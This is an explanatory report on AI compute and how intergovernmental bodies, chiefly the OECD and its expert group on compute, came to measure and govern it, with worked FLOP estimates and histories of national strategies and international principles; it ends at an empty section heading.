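# Compute in international AI governance: why intergovernmental bodies began working on it

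## What is AI compute, and which international bodies work on it?

AI compute is the hardware and software used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data, from which a system learns, and algorithms, the procedures by which it learns. Compute has become a subject of international policy since about 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the United Nations and a series of government summits have all asked how much of it countries have and who gets to use it.

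### Chips, training and inference

Most AI runs on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. The best known is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which chip makers first developed for rendering images. Others include Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon's Trainium. These chips suit AI because almost all current systems are neural networks, which spend most of their time multiplying and adding large blocks of numbers, and this work splits easily into pieces. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training. Accelerators cannot work without memory, storage, fast links to one another and software that divides up the work, which is why the OECD defines AI compute as "stacks" of hardware and software.

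Training builds a model from data. A large neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the computer runs an example through the network, measures how far off the output was, adjusts the weights slightly, and moves on to the next example. For a language model, the examples total trillions of words. Inference means using the finished model, with its weights fixed, to turn a new input, such as a question to a chatbot, into an output.

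One training run uses far more compute than one answer, but a developer trains a model only a few times, while every use of it requires inference. Over a system's lifetime, inference therefore usually uses more compute than training, according to the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). Company estimates from around that time, cited by Sastry and colleagues, are consistent with this. Google estimated that inference took 60 per cent of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of the workload in its cloud business. The balance may now be more even at the leading developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips and models, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its compute in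 2025 about equally between inference and research and development (which includes training).

### FLOP, FLOP/s and a worked example

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The number of FLOP measures how much computation is done, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine does it, much as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. People often confuse the two because "FLOPS" is used for both. Even the OECD's blueprint wrongly describes the number of operations that training requires as "floating-point operations per second".

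The two units meet in a simple formula, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses for models whose developers do not publish a total:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated peak performance that they reach in use. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips. According to Epoch AI, 30 to 50 per cent is typical of large training runs.

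Few developers disclose all four inputs. Reflection AI, an American company, did so for Beam, a language model whose weights anyone may download. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text, ran on 6,144 Nvidia GPUs with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Average utilisation was 18 per cent, which is low. The run lasted 21.9 days, and 77 per cent of that time went into progress that the final model kept. The rest went into crashes, restarts and other interruptions. That leaves about 1.46 million productive seconds:

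6,144 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.18 × (1.46 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The same number can also be estimated from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP for each active parameter (a weight that takes part in the calculation) and each token (a word or piece of a word). Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, and 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The two results are within 10% of each other, which is close for this kind of work, since Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it expects the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true value.

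Neither figure covers all of Beam's training. After pretraining, the model spent about four weeks in reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. This phase used about 10,500 GPUs, and for every GPU that updated the weights, four or five ran the model to produce attempts. A good part of what people call training compute is therefore inference, and the distinction between the two is becoming less clear.

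The compute needed to train a model varies enormously. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of five Romanian-language models that its developers pretrained on four GPUs in 59 days, using a total of about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, one four-hundredth of what Beam's pretraining took. The Italian model in *EngGPT2* (2026) took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP and at most 512 GPUs. At the top of the range, most of the Claude models that the American company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to its chief science officer, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A government that says its country should have "its own" language model may therefore mean a project that needs four chips or several thousand.

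### Where compute sits and who owns it

The OECD's blueprint lists three places where users find AI compute:

- in data centres, buildings full of computers with the power supply and cooling to match;
- in the cloud, where a customer rents computing over a network;
- at the "edge", on devices such as phones and sensors that run a finished model locally.

The list mixes location with means of access, since the cloud also consists of data centres. Providers offer cloud services by region, a geographic area that contains one or more availability zones, each with one or more data centres. Large training runs take place in data centres because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results over very fast links. A phone can only run inference on a fairly small model. Workstations and laptops fall in between, and the OECD's experts mention them as a way for students and junior researchers to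 get started.

The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives three reasons why governments care where compute is located, even though companies can rent it from another continent. Nearby machines respond faster, which matters for real-time applications. Data centres can bring investment and jobs. And a government has legal authority over machines on its own territory, so it can regulate them and secure access to them. Only 32 countries host data centres with the compute for advanced AI development, and more than 150 have none, according to University of Oxford research cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for telecommunications.

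Compute also differs in who owns it. The OECD distinguishes government-funded facilities, private clusters that firms run for themselves, and public cloud providers, which sell computing to any paying customer and are "public" only in that sense, not state-run. Governments and universities used to hold the largest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the public sector's share of the performance of known AI supercomputers fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40 to about 80 per cent. The shift may have been larger, since companies are less likely to publish details of their systems.

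Epoch AI estimates that five private-sector companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

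The OECD's types of owner overlap in practice. Four of those five companies (all but Meta) use part of their compute themselves and rent out the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. The user, the owner and the building can also be in three different countries. A firm in Kenya might rent from an American provider whose chips are in South Africa, and each of the three governments would have some reason to count that compute as its own and some reason not to.

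### Why compute differs from data and algorithms

Sastry and colleagues describe compute as what economists call rival and excludable. While one user is running on a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity, and whoever holds the chip can shut others out. By contrast, anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a published algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, and the original owner still has it. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

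Beam's training is a small example of the rivalry. Pretraining made no progress for 1.7 of the 21.9 days because Reflection AI needed its cluster for other purposes.

Compute is also a large, recurring expense. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. AI chips also need enough electricity to matter in national planning. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's stock of AI chips passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used GPU that serves as a unit of comparison, in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

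When a government shares compute, it either gives up machine time that its own researchers could have used or pays a provider for it. Sharing a dataset involves no such loss, because the government still has the data. Sharing trained models partly avoids the problem, because they are easy to copy. A country without a training cluster can download a model such as Beam and needs only enough compute to run it, though it then depends on choices that someone else made in training.

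Experts disagree somewhat about how measurable compute is. Sastry and colleagues call it easy to quantify, because chips are countable and have rated speeds. The OECD's experts concluded that an all-encompassing unit of AI compute had not been possible. Both are probably right, but about different tasks. Rating a cluster whose contents are known takes only simple arithmetic, but a national total has to cover machines that also do other work and companies that treat their capacity as a trade secret.

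### What intergovernmental bodies can and cannot do

An intergovernmental body is an organisation or forum whose members are states. It can publish data that a single government would struggle to gather. In *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2025) worked out for the OECD which countries host which kinds of rentable accelerator. An intergovernmental body can also advise governments. Digital Watch reported in *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* that France, as 2026 president of the G7, a club of seven large advanced economies, asked the OECD for a paper on openness in AI, and that the OECD counted easy access to compute as part of openness. Finally, such a body can bring members to agree on principles and then track what they do about them, which is the purpose of *The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026).

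Members can also pool money. The clearest case is EuroHPC, through which the European Union and participating countries jointly pay for supercomputers. Unlike most such bodies, the EU can also pass laws that bind its members.

Most international bodies that work on AI compute cannot give governments orders. The OECD's council can adopt binding decisions, but its AI Principles are a Recommendation, which puts political pressure on governments without legally binding them. UN General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding either. Most of the chips belong to companies, which are not members of these bodies, so an intergovernmental body has to persuade a government to spend, subsidise or regulate before anyone's access to chips changes.

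Four names recur in this field.

**The OECD** is a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly rich countries that works through statistics, policy analysis and common standards. Its Expert Group on AI Compute, formed in 2021, helps governments measure their domestic compute capacity and compare it with other countries', as the OECD's *AI Compute* explains.

**The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)** began in 2020 as a separate group of governments that brought experts together to work on practical AI projects. In July 2024 it combined with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name, according to the OECD.AI home page.

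**The United Nations** has 193 member states, including developing countries, most of which are not in the OECD. It works on AI through the General Assembly, the Secretary-General's office and agencies such as the ITU.

**The AI summits** are a series of meetings, each hosted by a different government. They have no treaty or fixed membership, so the host has a good deal of influence over the agenda.

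The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD countries adopt the AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI |
| June 2020 | Fifteen founding members launch GPAI |
| April 2021 | The OECD's expert group on compute starts regular meetings |
| 2023 | The OECD publishes its blueprint for national compute plans |
| November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park |
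| May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom host the second summit, in Seoul |
| July 2024 | GPAI and the OECD's AI work merge |
| September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which covers AI |
| February 2025 | France hosts the third summit, in Paris |
| 2025 | The OECD publishes its method for mapping public cloud compute |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi; the OECD publishes its AI index |

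## What did international AI policy cover before compute?

Between about 2017 and 2020, AI policy was mostly about how AI systems should behave and how countries could benefit from them. Governments wrote national strategies and international bodies wrote principles. Both kinds of text mention computing power, but usually only as a word or two in a list. This was the state of AI policy when the OECD's expert group on compute began regular meetings in April 2021.

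### The OECD Principles and the "digital ecosystem"

Other bodies borrowed heavily from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the AI Principles. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the text in May 2019.

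The first part sets out five principles of conduct for everyone who develops or operates AI: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Under the transparency principle, for example, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge any of its decisions that harm them.

The second part has five recommendations for governments, on research, a digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. Infrastructure comes up in the second, which is that governments should help build "a digital ecosystem for trustworthy AI" and widen access to it. The ecosystem includes "digital technologies and infrastructure, and mechanisms for sharing AI knowledge", which would cover chips and data centres but also broadband. The recommendation then names only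 one measure, the data trust, in which a trustee manages data on other people's behalf.

The Recommendation gives much more attention to data than to compute. It advises governments to consider public investment in open datasets but has no matching line about machines to process them. Its definition of "AI knowledge" lists data, code, algorithms, models, research and training programmes among the resources people need to take part in AI, but leaves out hardware.

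The commitment to a "digital ecosystem" later became the mandate for work on compute. In the OECD's *Measuring compute capacity*, members of the new task force quoted the commitment and argued that measuring compute was "foundational" to carrying out the Principles. This is a fair reading of a broad phrase, though probably not how most readers understood it in 2019, and the quoted words do not include "infrastructure". A less famous line in the last recommendation gives firmer support, because governments agreed there to develop "internationally comparable metrics" for AI research, development and deployment, and the task force's first job was measurement.

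The explicit wording came five years later, in May 2024, when ministers revised the Recommendation and expanded the ecosystem's contents to "data, AI technologies, computational and connectivity infrastructure". The OECD's summary of the main changes covers disinformation, safety, environmental sustainability and several other subjects, but does not mention this one. The compute group had already been working for three years when the revision was made.

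### The G20, GPAI and UNESCO

In June 2019 the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China, India and Brazil as well as many OECD members, issued AI principles that repeat the OECD's text almost word for word. The ecosystem recommendation, which mentions infrastructure, is identical. However, the G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles on conduct but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments, including this one, which is diplomatic wording for acknowledging a text without endorsing it.

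That reserve ended a year later, in July 2020, when the G20's digital ministers declared their support for both parts, according to the text in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI* reported that they also collected examples of what countries were doing under each recommendation, including the one on the digital ecosystem.

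GPAI grew out of a Canadian and French plan for an International Panel on AI. The two governments suggested eight themes in the panel's proposed mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in December 2018. Two were about data (one on collection and access, the other on control and privacy). The others were trust, adoption, the future of work, law and justice, human rights, and equity. None was about compute, although the panel was meant to follow "scientific and technological advances" and "geopolitical developments", either of which could have led it to the subject.

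The panel's draft declaration, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, comes a little closer to covering compute. Participants would commit to closing "digital divides (access, skills, benefits)" and encouraging investment in open datasets, open models and open source software. The list of investments does not include computing time, which, unlike the other items, cannot be copied.

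When GPAI launched in June 2020, its members had agreed on four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also gave the experts the urgent task of responding to COVID-19, but it does not mention infrastructure. This omission is more surprising than it would be in a list of values, because GPAI's purpose was to turn principles into practical projects, and practical projects in AI need computers.

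UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, went further than the others. Its *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which its experts revised after a consultation that drew more than 50,000 comments, has ten areas of policy action. One is data policy, which gets seven paragraphs, but none is compute. The main passage on infrastructure is the OECD's sentence with small changes: states should foster "a digital ecosystem for ethical development of AI systems at the national level".

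But the draft returns to the subject elsewhere, nearly always in connection with poorer countries. It says states should contribute infrastructure, along with money, data and expertise, to international co-operation on AI for development. A paragraph on monopolies warns that countries without infrastructure, skills and regulation are "more exposed and vulnerable to exploitation by large technology companies". This resembles the later argument about a compute divide, though the draft's remedy is to regulate monopolies rather than supply machines. The draft also says states should assess AI's energy consumption and carbon footprint, and favour methods that need less data and energy.

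UNESCO's members adopted the final text in November 2021. Negotiators had moved the sentences about sharing data from the ecosystem paragraph to the chapter on data, and had added that the ecosystem's purpose was "to address gaps in access to the AI system life cycle". A text for almost every country in the world thus addressed infrastructure and unequal access together. The text still contains no target, no measure of what countries have and no proposal for who should pay.

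### A count of forty national strategies

National governments had much the same priorities. They released more than sixty AI strategies between June 2017 and December 2020, according to Saurabh Mishra and Keith Strier in the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*. Mishra and Strier counted the words in forty of them. The average strategy had 23,202 words over sixty-five pages, and its sections on AI compute had 269 words, about 1.2 per cent of the total or roughly three quarters of a page.

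Mishra is an economist who had worked at Stanford University's institute for AI. Strier chaired the OECD's task force on compute and was also a vice president of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. His employer stood to gain if governments decided they had neglected compute, and the article recommends that each government draw up a national compute plan, possibly with a "strategic reserve". This does not make the count wrong, and anyone could repeat it because the strategies are public. However, the article does not explain how Mishra and Strier chose the forty strategies or decided what belonged in a section on compute.

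A word count is decent evidence of what a strategy's writers were thinking about, but poor evidence of what the government did. One sentence that funds a supercomputer matters more than ten pages on the importance of infrastructure, and a country may have put its computing plans in a separate document under its science ministry. No one knows what share of a strategy's words should be about computing, either, since ethics and education may take more words to discuss than hardware does.

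Mishra and Strier also claim more than their figures support. They describe the remaining 98.8 per cent as "vision", but by their own account the strategies covered education, the use of AI in public services and the modernisation of older industries, which are not all vision. They compare the result to a transport strategy with less than 2 per cent on roads and bridges. The comparison is flawed because a country can rent chips on another continent, but not roads.

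The average of 269 words may understate how much most strategies neglected the subject. The two name France, Norway, India and Singapore as exceptions with particularly comprehensive sections on infrastructure, some of which had detailed recommendations on the size and performance of systems. Forty strategies at that average make 10,760 words in total, so if those four had 1,500 words each, the other thirty-six would average only about 130.

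The OECD later repeated the general finding without the numbers, stating on its page on the subject that many national strategies "do not address domestic AI compute capacity". Strier also co-chaired the group behind the OECD's 2023 blueprint, so this is not really independent confirmation. The international texts are better support because they show the same imbalance and were not written to make a case about compute.

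### Why did compute get so little attention?

The task force's members gave two reasons in the OECD article. The first is that compute is highly technical and most policy makers lack the training to understand it. This can only be part of the answer, because how a neural network reaches a decision is also a hard technical question, and governments still wrote a principle about it. The difference may be that a minister can demand an explanation without knowing how to produce one, while estimating how much compute a country needs requires some knowledge of the machines.

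The second reason is the cloud. The task force thought many officials wrongly saw AI compute as a commodity that a country could buy as easily as ordinary IT services. Mishra and Strier make the same complaint, crediting the public cloud with widening access to computing but blaming it for "a state of complacency that AI compute will be there when we need it". Neither article gives much evidence of what officials believed, and the OECD one refers only to a 2019 American research plan.

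Still, the explanation is plausible, and the belief had some basis, since a university group that needed a few GPUs for a week could rent them. The assumption worked less well for the largest models, such as the language model GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Mishra and Strier put the cost of compute for such models at millions of dollars. The assumption also didn't address who owned the machines or whose laws applied to them.

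Relying on the cloud also fitted the economic policy of the time. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes a half-century in which deregulation and privatisation dominated policy making, and presents government-built cloud computing, datasets and models as a step away from those policies. If that is right, many governments were leaving compute to the market, as they did with most other digital infrastructure, rather than overlooking it.

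Timing probably matters at least as much. GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, a year after the OECD Principles and weeks before GPAI's launch. People who drafted AI policy in 2018 had seen facial recognition, biased hiring software and the misuse of personal data, and wrote about those. They had much less reason to think that the price of training would decide who could build the leading systems.

In *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, a note on how the group would work, Strier attributes the lack of common measures for compute partly to the focus on data and algorithms. Without those measures, strategies contained little about compute beyond the fact that it was important, which reinforced that focus.

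### How work on compute differs

The table compares the two kinds of policy in their typical forms.

| | AI policy, 2017–2020 | Work on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The conduct of AI systems and of the people responsible for them | A physical stock of chips and data centres |
| Question | What is acceptable? | How much is there, and for whom? |
| Tools | Principles, guidance, impact assessments | Statistics, public investment, pooling of machines |
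| Expertise | Law, ethics, human rights, labour policy, computer science | Chips, cloud markets, supercomputing, energy, statistics |

Compute requires different policy tools than principles do because it is rival, meaning that one party's use leaves less for others. Agreeing on principles is therefore easier than agreeing to share compute, and a statement that everyone should have access does not increase the supply of chips.

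Work on compute required different expertise, which brought in different people. The contributors thanked in the OECD's blueprint include staff from Nvidia, Intel, Lenovo, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and people from public research computing. One former co-chair, Satoshi Matsuoka, came from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute with a major supercomputing centre. Trade unions, which had helped draft the Principles, are not among the listed affiliations. A group like this needs companies that make or rent out hardware because they know the most about it, but those companies also have a commercial interest in whether it finds that countries have enough compute.

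The columns overlap somewhat. The 2019 Recommendation already includes public investment and metrics, as tools for research policy. How much compute is enough is also not a purely technical question, because it depends on what the compute is for. Strier's note lists economic growth, scientific research, support for start-ups, the detection of cyber-threats and faster responses to natural disasters as possible goals. A country that cares most about disaster response needs different machines from one that wants to train a large language model, and choosing between them is as political as anything in the Principles.

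### Supercomputers came first

Governments had, however, worried about computing power for decades. Brookings' *How countries are leveraging computing power* dates the first true supercomputer to 1964, when the CDC 6600 came out. By the late 2010s the United States, China, Japan and European countries were investing heavily in the "exascale race", a contest to build a machine capable of 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Some of this work was already international, such as EuroHPC, the joint European programme, which dates from 2018, before the OECD had AI principles.

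Governments had also restricted computing power, both nationally and multilaterally. In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply processors for Chinese supercomputers. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, some forty states had long co-ordinated their export controls on computers above a threshold in operations per second. Today's controls on AI chips are much broader.

These programmes were mostly for science and security, though, and a good supercomputer is not necessarily a good AI cluster. The standard ranking of supercomputers tests arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, the precision that climate and physics simulations often need. AI training usually needs only 16 bits or fewer, which chips can process much faster. The 6,144 GPUs that trained the language model Beam have a combined rated speed of about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, nominally fourteen times the goal of the exascale race, but at the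 lower precision. A government could do well in that race and still know very little about its capacity for AI, so the OECD's experts recommended measuring AI compute separately from general-purpose computing.

In *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial*, a message to the American library and research-computing community, Clifford Lynch called the OECD's blueprint the first thinking he had seen on planning national compute for AI specifically, rather than for high-performance computing in general. Lynch was the director of the Coalition for Networked Information, an association in that field, so he would probably have known of earlier work.

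Compute gained a new place in multilateral AI policy around 2020. Until then, it had been part of the phrase "digital technologies and infrastructure". By contrast, a World Bank report with data up to June 2025 gives compute its own chapter. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the American think tank CNAS, counts a government project as "sovereign AI" only if substantial public money goes into domestic compute, models or data.

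## Why did the OECD set up a task force on AI compute?

In October 2020 the OECD proposed a small group of experts to work out how much AI compute countries had. It argued mainly that governments were making large investments without this information. The group still exists and is now called the Expert Group on AI Compute.

### How the group started

The OECD could add the task force to an existing structure, its Network of Experts on AI. The network first met in early 2020 and had three working groups, on classifying AI systems, trustworthy AI and national policies. The OECD's one-page concept note *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (2020) proposed adding a task force on compute in "late 2020 or early 2021".

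Sources give different starting dates because they refer to different events. The OECD's web page on the group dates its creation to late 2020, which must refer to the decision to create it, since it had few members then. In January 2021 the American technology site VentureBeat reported that the OECD was still assembling the group and planned for up to 30 people. Global Government Forum's *OECD audits global capacity to support government AI* (2021), dated 28 January, also described recruitment as under way. The group began meeting online every three to four weeks in April 2021, according to the OECD's blueprint. In December 2021 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, the government delegates who oversaw the work, received a scoping note with the next steps.

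The work took longer than planned. Officials had told VentureBeat that an initial framework would be ready by autumn 2021 and that data collection would follow. The committee didn't approve the blueprint containing the framework until December 2022, and the OECD still labelled its list of possible indicators "under discussion". A pilot study in 2023 produced the first data on public cloud compute.

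The group has little formal power. Expert groups are advisory under the OECD's terms of reference (OECD, 2024). They are not official OECD bodies and cannot issue guidance on the organisation's behalf. Their members are unpaid volunteers, and the Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, co-ordinates them. A committee of governments approved the blueprint, which gives it more weight than the group's own opinions would have.

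### New names and recent work

By early 2023 the task force had also taken on the environmental effects of computing and become the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate. Its name no longer includes "climate". That change probably came in 2025 or 2026, because an older OECD page, *AI Compute and the Environment*, uses the longer name but already describes the method for mapping cloud compute that the OECD published in 2025. An OECD staff profile, *Verena Weber*, gives a different name, the Expert Group on AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience.

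The task has changed less than the name. The OECD's current page describes it in almost the same words as the 2020 concept note.

The main product of 2025 was the working paper on public cloud compute by Lehdonvirta and colleagues. The OECD presents it as a way to put the blueprint's data-collection framework into practice. One of the paper's five authors, Celine Caira, had also led the drafting of the blueprint. It is harder to tell how much the expert group contributed, because the OECD describes the paper as a collaboration with researchers from Oxford University Innovation.

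The OECD has since automated the count and promises regular updates on its data page. It also intended the figures to feed into its AI index, which came out in February 2026. Other parts of the organisation now work on compute too. Its Competition Committee discussed AI infrastructure in December 2025, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026).

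In 2021 VentureBeat reported that the task force would start with data centres and supercomputers run by government agencies, then cover state-owned "national AI clouds", and leave out public cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. The published data, however, cover only public cloud providers. The OECD says it began there because public cloud is open to many kinds of user and is more transparent than private clusters or government facilities.

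### The reasons the OECD gave

The most practical reason was that governments were spending without data. Karine Perset, administrator of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, told VentureBeat that member countries had nothing to help them assess what they had and what they needed, and that some were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". In his note on how the task force would work, Strier put public spending on AI programmes at "billions to hundreds of billions per country". He gave no source, and the upper figure is hard to believe for that time.

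Neither of them named a government that had bought the wrong thing, so they showed a risk of waste rather than actual waste. In the blueprint, the OECD made the stronger claim that no country had sufficient data on its AI compute or a targeted plan for it. But the same document mentions a Canadian assessment of researchers' needs and a British review of compute, both at least partial attempts to fill these gaps.

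A second reason was that nobody had agreed on what to count. Strier wrote that governments lacked "widely accepted definitions, standards, and benchmarks". For instance, it was unclear whether a foreign company's data centre counts as domestic compute. If each country compiles figures by its own rules, the figures cannot be compared, so an international organisation is well placed to settle such questions. This is probably the best reason, because it explains why the OECD in particular should do the work.

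It also had the clearest mandate. The OECD's concept note cites the broad commitment to a digital ecosystem in the AI Principles and an instruction to the OECD's digital committee to "further develop the measurement framework for evidence-based AI policies". The committee's programme for 2021 and 2022 already included better measurement of AI adoption, and the task force fitted under that heading.

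The OECD's third reason was that policy had concentrated on data and algorithms, leaving compute "comparatively overlooked". The national strategies and international principles of the time support this claim, but it would be hard to make today. Secretary-General Mathias Cormann told the India summit that large technology companies planned to invest nearly three-quarters of a trillion dollars in AI infrastructure in 2026 alone, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026).

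Unequal access became a reason slightly later. Neither the concept note nor Strier's process note mentions a compute divide. Strier raised the idea in January 2021, telling VentureBeat that the gap then opening between elite American universities and the rest would also open between countries. The analogy may not hold, since governments can raise money in ways that a small university can't. By 2023 the OECD had made the divide central, and described the group as helping countries "work towards closing" it. Whether a lack of compute holds countries back is a separate empirical question.

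Finally, governments wanted to know how they ranked. The concept note calls compute a "key enabler" of economic growth and competitiveness. Strier promised a visual benchmarking tool that would show policymakers how competitive their country was and what it would take "to ensure their digital sovereignty". These aims are in some tension with closing the divide, because a ranking that shows which countries lack compute can also encourage those near the top to spend more to stay there.

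### Three questions and a comparison with oil

Strier reduced the task to three questions that any head of government should be able to answer:

1. How much AI compute does the country have?
2. How does that compare with other countries?
3. Is it enough?

He planned one product for each: a framework for measuring compute, a tool for comparing countries, and a model for judging sufficiency. In the blueprint, the OECD swapped the last two, putting sufficiency before comparison. The documents don't explain the change, but it makes sense because a country's rank doesn't show whether it has enough compute for its own needs and plans.

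The third question is political. VentureBeat's reporter called it almost a philosophical question about a nation's priorities, but also noted a practical trade-off, since many smaller machines reach more users than a single giant one.

So far the OECD has partly answered the first two questions and left the third to governments. Its data show which types of chip are available in which cloud zones, but not how many chips there are. This is enough to distinguish countries with some advanced public cloud compute from those with none, but not to show which of two countries has more. The OECD also warns against treating the results as a definitive measure of success, because one country may sensibly build its own supercomputer while another rents compute abroad.

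The best-known argument for the project came from Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI who joined the task force at the start. He told VentureBeat that it would be hard to build national and international policy around electricity or oil if nobody measured them. Compute is a key input to AI, so measuring it would quantify one part of a country's AI capacity.

The comparison supports the case that measurement is worthwhile, but it is less useful for judging whether measurement is feasible. A kilowatt-hour is the same everywhere and a meter records it, whereas accelerators differ greatly in capability, and a national count of chips would not show how many were in use. VentureBeat also pointed out that companies had no obligation to give the task force any information.

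### The case for monitoring AI more broadly

Clark, by then at Anthropic, developed the argument that August in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, a paper written with Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). They proposed that governments measure AI continuously, as they already do with inflation and road traffic. They wrote that facial recognition, deepfakes and biased software had all caught governments off guard, even though the underlying research had been going on in public for more than a decade.

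Most of the paper is about testing AI systems and tracking research, and it treats compute as one input among several. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to know what share of the talent, data and computing power each actor controlled. They suggested using information on compute mainly for science funding and early warning. Governments could estimate from research papers how much computation each result took, and if the cost of certain projects rose ten- to a hundredfold, they could make sure that some researchers could still afford to work at that scale. A government that knows who is using a lot of compute also has some idea of where the next powerful system will come from, because more computation in training goes with greater potential for benefit and harm, particularly in language models.

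The OECD's project can help with the first of these but hardly with the second, because a national total does not show which company is using the chips or for what. Whittlestone and Clark also say that governments should learn only what an ordinary customer could, without privileged access to companies' internal information. This rule works for published research, but it makes early warning difficult because a large training run may become public only when it is over. The OECD's cloud data meet the rule because they come from interfaces that any customer can query.

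Some later proposals go much further. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and "hardware stockpiles". The paper is about preventing catastrophe, while the OECD group began with investment planning, and these purposes require different data even when both are described as measuring compute. Measurement is also still incomplete. A 2026 issue of Import AI, Clark's newsletter, relayed the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's view that governing AI directly would require better measurement and accounting of compute.

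Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did not build their own capacity to measure AI, the private sector would probably fund schemes that served "narrow commercial interests". They proposed that governments set the objectives and keep control of the core data, even if outsiders did some of the work. They thought that gathering experts was generally too slow and ad hoc, but allowed that it could be the best method where very little was known, which was arguably true of compute in 2021.

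### Who was in the group

Industry was prominent from the start. The concept note lists many organisations to invite, including chip makers, cloud providers, data centre operators and consulting firms, as well as public bodies such as the European Commission and the US National Science Foundation. The only individual it names is Keith Strier, a vice president at Nvidia, who had "indicated interest in co-chairing". The OECD would look for a second co-chair "with complementary expertise".

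Strier was first the chair and later one of three co-chairs. When the blueprint came out in 2023, the other two were Clark, of Anthropic, and Tamsin Heath, an official in the British government's digital department. The OECD lists three former co-chairs: Jennifer Tyldesley and Sana Khareghani, both British officials, and Satoshi Matsuoka of RIKEN, the Japanese research institute.

The membership list of February 2023 has 61 names. By the OECD's own labels they divide as follows:

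| Group | People |
|---|---|
| National governments' delegations | 25 |
| Business | 16 |
| Civil society and academia | 12 |
| OECD staff and one consultant | 8 |

Two of the sixteen business members worked for Nvidia. Industry had a slightly larger presence than the labels show, because researchers from the AI companies Hugging Face and MosaicML (one of whom was also at Harvard) are listed under civil society and academia, and a board member of a German AI industry association is listed under Germany. People from companies were still a minority.

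The group was worried about a divide between advanced and emerging economies, but it heard mostly from countries that were better supplied with compute. The list includes delegates from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore, but none from India, China or any African government.

### The objection about vendor influence

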